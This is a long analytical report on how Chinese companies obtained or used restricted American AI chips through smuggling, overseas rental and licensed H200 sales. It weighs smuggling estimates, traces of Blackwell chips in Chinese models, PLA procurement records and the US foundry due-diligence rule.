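Chinese companies had ways to get or use American AI chips that did not depend on the gap in the headquarters test. Smugglers brought chips into China, data centers in other countries rented computing power to Chinese customers, and from December 2025 the US government allowed licensed sales of the H200. The number of chips BIS licensed is well documented, but the amount of computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is mostly unknown.

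### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time.

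An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller than the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips.

A smuggled chip can leave evidence when someone diverts it from the legitimate supply chain and when someone sells it in China, as usually happens. Epoch estimated the total separately from each kind of evidence, then combined the results.

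For diversion, it collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that computing power:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a California server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch counts this as 141,000 H100-equivalents.
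- Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch then used a Monte Carlo simulation to adjust the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and for smuggling that nobody has detected. The simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the range of results. A simplified calculation with a single value for each quantity shows how the adjustments work.

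| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total in the 12 cases | 282,000 |
| Use the midpoint of Epoch's ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed | 191,000 |
| Assume that 80 percent of the reporting is accurate | 153,000 |
| Assume that the cases are 25 percent of all smuggling | 612,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000. The estimate depends most on the last step, which adjusts for the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators detected. The simplified total would be about 1.5 million if they had detected only 10 percent and about 190,000 if they had detected 80 percent.

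Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. This part of the model follows an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Reporters can find dealers because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China and the dealers want customers. In 2024, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

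Epoch assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch also assumed that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass the dealers, which would raise the total to nearly 150,000. Its estimates are higher because its model allows for a few very large dealers. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

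### How reliable is the smuggling estimate?

The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch based it partly on studies in which investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion cases and 33 percent of corporate fraud cases. Epoch argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illegal trades because catching one repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

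The two largest cases are also uncertain. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, though prosecutors say that most of the front company's orders went there. Megaspeed's missing chips could be in a data center that Nvidia did not inspect, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. The strongest evidence is for much smaller numbers, such as the 1,776 H100s that a plea deal indicates arrived there.

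Epoch's combined estimate looks more precise than the estimate from either method alone. The diversion method gives a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the resale method gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged random draws from the two, which narrowed the range. This works well if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely heavily on the same kind of news investigation and probably count some of the same chips.

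Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That claim is stronger than its own model supports, since the model gives about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the estimates don't strongly confirm one another.

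The evidence is good enough to conclude that smugglers have brought at least tens of thousands of advanced chips into China, and probably several hundred thousand, including Blackwell chips. The Financial Times found in 2025 that the B200 was the most sought-after model on China's gray market and was widely available there. Part of Blaze Media's headline is therefore true, but for a different reason than the article gives. These chips reached China through shipments that were illegal under every interpretation of the rules.

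### Routes through Southeast Asia

Customs records offer a partial check on these figures. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch analysis. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference. Smugglers have a reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia, which has cooperated with the United States, but much less reason to mislead officers in China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch's Supermicro figures, the missing exports would amount to roughly 100,000 chips.

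Part of the difference could have innocent explanations. Countries' trade records often disagree, for example because one country leaves out goods that only pass through its ports. The servers may also contain ordinary processors that need no license. The figures are consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but don't prove it.

In September, C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit whose analyst commented on the CBS investigation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

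This is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. It would miss a server declared as "computer parts", for example. Its evidence is therefore useful for identifying smuggling routes but not for estimating how much moves through them. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered another investigation that month, which put sales to China in the billions of dollars.

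Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, after pressure from Washington, and has since intercepted some. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars. The sender had declared the servers as computer components and planned to send them on to another place in Asia.

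Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure, in October, of $12.2 million worth of servers with a similar false declaration. Malaysian officials did not publicly name China as the destination in either case. The seizures show that smugglers still used this method after BIS issued the May 31 guidance, and that authorities intercept some of these shipments.

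### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without buying or importing them. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys B200 servers and installs them in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centers. A developer in Shenzhen rents the servers, uploads its software and training data, and trains a model there. The developer then downloads the finished model, while the servers stay in Malaysia.

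Before November 2026 this was generally lawful, because the license requirements applied to exporting, reexporting or transferring a chip, and the developer in Shenzhen received only the results of its calculations. Epoch notes that the provider still had to screen customers against sanctions lists and comply with restrictions on certain uses. For example, a cloud company could not knowingly help a customer develop nuclear weapons.

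In China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu says that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". This is roughly right about rental but oversimplifies the rules, because the headquarters test depends on who buys the chip. If the developer's own subsidiary had bought the same servers for the same data center, the seller would have needed a license, at least on BIS's reading.

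This made the legal difference between renting and owning much larger than the practical difference. A company that rents a whole data center for several years can train the same models as one that owns it. The main disadvantage of renting is that the owner, or the US government, may be able to cut off access.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented computing power. The largest figure for a single customer comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint* cites. The Journal reported that workers were installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, to use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

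If the chips are B200s, they are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s, or one-eighth of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. By comparison, the Jakarta racks that INF Tech used held about 2,300 chips.

Other evidence shows that Chinese companies commonly rent computing power abroad, but not how much they rent. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in summer 2026 that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after BIS restricted rentals in November. This suggests that both companies rented more than a little computing power abroad, though their shortage of chips at home may also have prompted the warnings.

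### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The US Treasury was to receive 25 percent of every sale. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 through the rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule covers the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and less powerful chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions to that review:

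- The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that chips for those customers need.
- The total computing power of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
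- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use. It must also explain how the buyer will check its customers and keep prohibited users from gaining remote access.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of any customers from China and seven other places who will rent the chips remotely. It has to get this information from the buyer or another party to the sale.

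The last condition made BIS stricter about some older chips in China than about newer ones elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company that wanted H200s had to identify its Chinese customers in advance, but until November, a Malaysian company could rent B200s to the same customers without telling BIS.

The testing requirement also affects the chips' route. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, so Nvidia cannot use it to send an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai and has to send the chip to the United States first. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, writes that this detour lets the US government collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

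### Why few of the licensed chips arrived

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868 and says the records cover December 2025 through May 2026.

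| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 |
| Total | 879,868 |

BIS approved much less than the companies wanted. Nvidia had asked in a single application to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee also objected to the intermediaries in some of Nvidia's applications, calling them possible fronts for smuggling. One was Aivres, the Chinese-owned server maker in California.

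An approval allows a company to ship chips but does not mean that it did. Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) reports that the records list many of the licenses as approved but not shipped. Chris McGuire overlooked this distinction when he said that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on a Pentagon list. The four buyers named in the table account for 31 percent of the approvals, but the records do not show their share of the deliveries.

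China's government was a major reason for the delay. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which for months approved almost none. The government was reportedly reluctant to let companies buy H200s while China's own chip industry was growing. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips but that no chips had arrived.

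Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government relaxed its position in August. The Financial Times found that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

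China still wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, but BIS's default was to deny licenses for Chinese companies' data centers in places like Malaysia. Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland and the United States treats it as part of China for export controls. But it did not have enough electricity for the chips. Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s that it had made largely for Chinese customers.

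In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) argues that the deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chipmakers had already taken over much of the market. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November, according to its statement in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The report also says that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

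If "several" means three to five companies, they received 30,000 to 50,000 chips, or about 3 to 6 percent of the approved number. Smaller buyers may also have received some. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so full delivery would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models

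On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips to create six AI models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released the models between April and November 2026. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

These companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can examine them. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides the work of generating them among its processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores arrange the random numbers differently, even from the same seed.

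Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for the ones that best matched these traces. Two models matched 148 cores, the number in Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300 chips. The other four matched 152 cores, the number in the Blackwell GB200 and GB300. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper, the older Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200.

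The matches are too strong to be coincidences. In a search this large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations from the average. The best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations away. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue's group reproduced two of the Chinese models' patterns on real Blackwell chips. A specially configured AMD chip could produce a similar pattern, but the group ruled this out for one model and considers it very unlikely for the others.

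The traces identify the chip that generated the starting numbers. A developer could in theory generate them on one Blackwell server and train the model on other hardware, but would have little reason to. If the developers also trained on Blackwell chips, Unemployment Labs estimates that each model needed about 500 to 3,000 of them for two to three months.

But the traces do not show where the chips were or who owned them, because a B200 has the same number of cores and leaves the same pattern whether it is in Shenzhen or Johor. Licensed sales are an unlikely explanation, since there are no reports of BIS licensing Blackwell chips for China. Smuggling, rental and purchases by foreign subsidiaries remain possible.

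The size of the clusters does not show which route was used either, because any of these routes could have supplied a few thousand chips. The 152-core chips are slight evidence for overseas data centers, because Nvidia's GB200 typically comes in a rack of 72 chips, which is harder to smuggle than an ordinary server.

News reports suggest that different companies may have used different routes. Kratsios's statement about Moonshot concerned chips in Thailand. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the idea "far-fetched".

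Some large Chinese companies may not have switched to Blackwell. The newest Alibaba and Tencent models that Unemployment Labs could analyze matched Hopper chips. The method cannot distinguish between H200s, H100s and H800s, so the chips could be any of these. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China before the United States restricted it in 2023.

### The routes compared

The estimates in the table cover different periods and use different units, so they do not add up to a total.

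| Route | Legal status under US rules | Best available figure | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | License required since November 2023, but officials and lawyers disagree about the most powerful chips during the gap period | Hundreds of thousands of chips, according to one unnamed industry source | Weak: the source's method and the buyers' names are not public |
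| Smuggling into China | Illegal | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI) | Good for individual cases, weaker for the total, which depends on a guess about undetected smuggling |
| Remote access to chips abroad | Generally lawful before November 2026 | No reliable total; about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance in Malaysia | Good evidence that it happens, poor evidence of its scale |
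| Licensed sales of the H200 and MI325X | Lawful with a license | 879,868 chips approved, probably tens of thousands delivered | Strong for approvals, moderate for deliveries |

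## Could the chips serve China's military?

Jung describes the chips as the "most militarily consequential". In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, NPR, 2026), Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, similarly argues that advanced American chips in China could threaten US military superiority. An army could use Blackwell chips, but the published records of what China's military has tried to buy mostly concern older Nvidia chips, and the newest chip has little advantage for some military work.

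### What an army would do with data-center chips

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls the use of AI in war "intelligentized warfare". According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the term covers weapons, command and control, logistics and "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and striking it. A Pentagon report quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* says that in 2024 China invested in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns.

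A weapon itself rarely needs a data-center chip. To build a drone that recognizes tanks, engineers train a model on labeled images in a data center, compress it and load it onto a small chip in the drone. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, so an 80-watt-hour battery, about what a small camera drone carries, would run one for less than five minutes even with the propellers off. Nvidia's Jetson modules, which it sells for robots and drones, need only tens of watts.

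Blackwell chips could therefore help an army develop autonomous weapons, as Jung's unnamed analysts warn, but the chips would stay in the data center. A model that only recognizes vehicles is small enough to train on a single server with older chips. Large clusters matter more for the big language models that might summarize intelligence or help plan operations. But an army could adapt a model whose weights a Chinese company has published, which takes far less computing power than training a new one.

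Blackwell's advantage also depends on the type of calculation. Physicists have traditionally simulated explosions and airflow with 64-bit numbers, which are much more precise than the 8-bit numbers common in AI. Nvidia lists the H200 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and the B200 at about 37 trillion, so the older H200 can be faster for this work. Password cracking consists of many independent guesses, which an army can spread over older chips or even gaming cards.

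Blackwell chips help most with training large models and running them on huge amounts of data, such as satellite images or intercepted messages. Jung's description is reasonable for those uses but too broad for military computing as a whole.

### The WireScreen study

The best evidence of what the PLA has tried to buy is *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), by a former White House cyber official. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published the study on 1 June 2026, the day after BIS posted the guidance.

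Costello analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific model of accelerator, a processor designed to do many calculations at once. He examined 20 purchases in detail and mapped 374 companies involved in the trade. WireScreen's announcement of the study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), gives counts for four Nvidia chips.

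| Nvidia chip | Generation | Restricted for China since | Procurement records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 2022 | 177 |
| A800, a version of the A100 for China | Ampere | 2023 | 70 |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | 58 |
| H800, a version of the H100 for China | Hopper | 2023 | 17 |
| Blackwell data-center chips | Blackwell | Launch | No count given |

The four counts add up to 322. If no record names more than one of these chips, that is about 60 percent of the records that name a model. The announcement does not mention Blackwell. This is only weak evidence that the PLA had no interest in it, because Nvidia began selling the A100 in 2020 but shipped Blackwell in large numbers only from 2025, the last year in the study.

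Not all the records suggest a violation of the chip controls. Some requests were for chips the United States had not yet restricted, and Nvidia could legally sell the A800 in China for about a year. Buyers on the Entity List needed a license even then.

The buyers included the Air Force, the Joint Logistics Support Force and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The New York Times reported that the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, was the largest buyer among the service branches. Other units that sought the chips simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games.

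A few records include the chips' intended use. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required them to support hashcat, a password-cracking program. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s with security equipment from American companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practicing attacks on networks, though the equipment would also suit defensive training.

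Many of the requests were small. Exovera found a January 2025 notice in which the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, planned to buy one server with eight H100s. In the largest contract in WireScreen's study, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked computers, for about $55 million.

WireScreen did not say in its announcement which chips that cluster contained. The price averaged about $116,000 per node, less than half the typical price of an eight-chip Nvidia server, so many of the nodes probably had fewer or weaker accelerators, and some may have had none.

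### Did the military receive the chips?

The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not whether the chips were finally delivered, as The New York Times points out. The Wire China, a business magazine, also notes that the records do not indicate whether restricted items reached the military. WireScreen's headline nevertheless says the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military.

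The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute, could not complete some of its purchases after the 2022 and 2023 export controls and had to readvertise them in another form. A study that treated every request as a delivery would count the same chips twice.

Even so, some of the chips probably arrived. Military buyers kept requesting Nvidia's products for years and changed their methods when supplies became scarce, which they would have had little reason to do if it never worked. Some used shell companies. Others asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the order looked like a purchase of Chinese equipment. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt to the controls.

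The PLA can also rent computing time on chips it doesn't own. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing time. Military staff submit a job, and Paratera runs it in a data center in China. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the rental rate for an H800 in a civilian contract from 2026, the money would pay for about 230 chips running nonstop for a year. Renting leaves customs officers with nothing to intercept, and a chip's original seller can't easily know that the military is using it.

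### Universities with military ties

Universities are less directly linked to the military, but the records of their purchases are more recent. The best-documented case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a little-known Chinese supplier for about $123,000, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (Reuters, 2026). The January rule on H200 sales did not lift the restrictions on listed universities, and BIS normally denies licenses for exports to them.

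The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing power. The contracts and the two H200s together account for at least 58 chips, all from the Ampere and Hopper generations.

The H200s the university bought were for its management school, which is unlikely to design weapons. Its cybersecurity school rented 16 more to adapt and train AI models. Another institute rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. Engineers use such simulations to design missiles and aircraft, but also bridges and wind turbines. Each of these projects could be civilian, though the university's other research is a good reason for BIS to refuse a license.

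Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. They show Beihang University, which does research for military aviation, buying four A800s in April. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfill an order before they announce the winner, which makes delivery more likely. The records contain little information about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

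Other journalists have found similar cases:

- Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that four universities, two of them with links to the PLA, had bought Supermicro servers containing restricted chips.
- Bloomberg identified at least seven universities supporting the armed forces and defense industry that were seeking H200s.
- CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, two of them within the preceding few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

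These numbers should not be added together, because the reporters used similar records and some of the universities appear in more than one investigation.

C4ADS looked at contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had spent about $1.7 million on at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven ordinary AI servers. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry, according to C4ADS (2026), but the ties can be remote.

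*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) gives the example of Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer. The university wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal by remote control, and it had not yet awarded the contract. Despite the university's defense connection, this example does not show that it wanted the chips for defense.

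Blackwell chips do appear in one set of university records. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has ties to the defense establishment, awarded contracts for Nvidia chips including the RTX 5090 between November 2025 and May 2026. The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell chip, but it is a gaming card and much weaker than the B200.

### Does the military need Nvidia?

Nvidia denies that China's military relies on its chips. Its spokesperson John Rizzo told The New York Times that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He said it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology, and called the idea that it relied on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly".

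Some evidence supports this. Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy domestic technology, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found military contracts with companies that use Huawei's AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026. The military also has a security reason to avoid equipment from a country it might fight.

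China has a large supply of domestic chips, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, found in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail Nvidia's. It also found that China is behind in memory and in software comparable to CUDA, which programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). A military unit with programs written for CUDA may prefer an old A100 to a newer Huawei chip because it would not have to rewrite them.

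Rizzo also argued that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested. This is a poor standard for military use. Unemployment Labs estimated that Chinese companies needed only 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips to train each model it examined, and the Cyberspace Force unit wanted just four servers to crack passwords.

The procurement records are good evidence that parts of the PLA preferred Nvidia's chips, since those units kept seeking them when they were expensive and hard to get. The records do not show that the military depends on those chips. According to FDD (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report on China described the Chinese military as still reliant on American AI chips. Testing that claim would require knowing how many Huawei chips the PLA has and which tasks they cannot do.

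Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and WireScreen sells the kind of data companies use to check their customers. Neither addresses an indirect effect. If a Chinese internet company rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia, it may need fewer Huawei chips, which leaves more for other buyers, including the military.

### What the Pentagon's list proves

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon added Alibaba in June 2026. Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which also appear in BIS's licensing records, are on the list too.

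The legal definition covers much more than the arms manufacturers the name suggests. It includes companies that the PLA owns or controls and "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defense industry. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. A company can count as a contributor if, for example, it has a research partnership with the industry ministry or belongs to an industrial zone set up under the policy.

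Alibaba's listing therefore shows that the Pentagon considers it part of China's defense industry or a contributor to it. It doesn't show that Alibaba has given chips or computing time to the PLA, or that its chips in Malaysia have a military purpose. The listing also doesn't create an export license requirement. BIS uses the Entity List and the headquarters test for that.

The list is more useful as a warning. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, and a cloud company can rent the same servers to a shop, a university and a military contractor. An exporter that sees Alibaba on the list has reason to ask who Alibaba's cloud customers are.

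### From a data center in Malaysia to the PLA

Several things would have to happen for China's military to benefit from chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought during the gap period. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary obtains Blackwell chips for a data center in Malaysia | Probable for some subsidiaries, but no documented purchase that relied on the gap |
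| Someone moves the chips to China | Good evidence of smuggling through Malaysia, but none about these chips |
| Or people in China use the chips remotely | Good evidence that Chinese companies use data centers in Malaysia this way |
| A military unit or contractor gains access to the chips, or to a model trained on them | Good evidence that military buyers sought and rented older Nvidia chips in China, but none that traces their computing power to Malaysia |
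| The unit uses them for military work | A few stated purposes, such as password cracking, all for older chips |

Only one of the second and third steps is necessary. Remote use is easier because nobody has to get a server past customs. It could help the military even if the military had no access to the data center. A company could train a model in Malaysia and publish the weights, and a PLA unit could download them.

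The main weakness is that the evidence for different steps concerns different chips. The smuggled servers that C4ADS traced through Malaysia have not been shown to come from a Chinese subsidiary's data center, and the A100s that the Cyberspace Force sought in January 2024 cannot have come through a gap that opened in May 2025. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, a December 2026 commentary, does not make these distinctions. It says that "Chinese business rivals and the Chinese military" have $10 billion worth of restricted chips, without separating the two groups.

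Investigators could test this connection with the kinds of records that could settle the Megaspeed allegations, but they would also have to find out whether a customer in China was working for the PLA.

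## Could Chinese firms have had advanced chips made for them abroad?

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can design its own, but it needs someone to manufacture them. US controls on chipmaking technology limit what factories in China can produce, so Chinese designers have looked to foreign foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, which make chips to other companies' designs. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to check more carefully what they are making and for whom. The second gap that Jung mentions concerns those checks, and BIS did not address it in the May 31 guidance or the June follow-up answer.

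### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. The United States had severely restricted exports to Huawei since 2020.

Huawei got chips made by TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Moolenaar describes the case in a letter to Kessler dated 6 August 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). TSMC made Sophgo roughly $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into individual chips, called dies. Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. TSMC faces a potential $1 billion penalty and has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

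Sophgo did not need to hide that it was Chinese. According to Moolenaar, Chinese companies and their fronts could get restricted chips by lying to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries one warning sign to look for, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory found in many AI chips. BIS later concluded that a chip could exceed the AI chip thresholds with fewer transistors. Foundries also had trouble checking a customer's claims, because contracts could forbid them to analyze the design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway.

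Packaging also meant that a foundry might never learn how many transistors a finished processor had. A processor often contains several dies, and the company that assembles them may not be the one that made them. If a foundry's process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 300 square millimeters has 30 billion, well below the warning level. If the customer then has another company put two of these dies in each package, the finished processor has 60 billion.

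### What the Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires

BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published on 16 January 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries and packaging companies could no longer rely on a customer's description of its chip and had to start by presuming that the chip was controlled.

The presumption covers logic chips (processors rather than memory) that a foundry makes with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or that have non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. BIS chose these criteria because a foundry knows which process it is using, whatever the customer says. The criteria also cover many chips unrelated to AI. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the effects were wider than the industry had expected.

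The foundry must presume that such a chip is a 3A090.a item and that its designer intends it for data centers. The second presumption matters, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, because 3A090.a excludes some chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, and a customer could otherwise claim that its chip was for another use.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

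- **The designer has the right status.** BIS named 33 "approved" designers that the government had vetted, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Tesla. It also created a category of "authorized" designers, with headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which consist mostly of US allies. They cannot be located in Country Group D:5 or Macau or have an ultimate parent there, and they must give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS every quarter.
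- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
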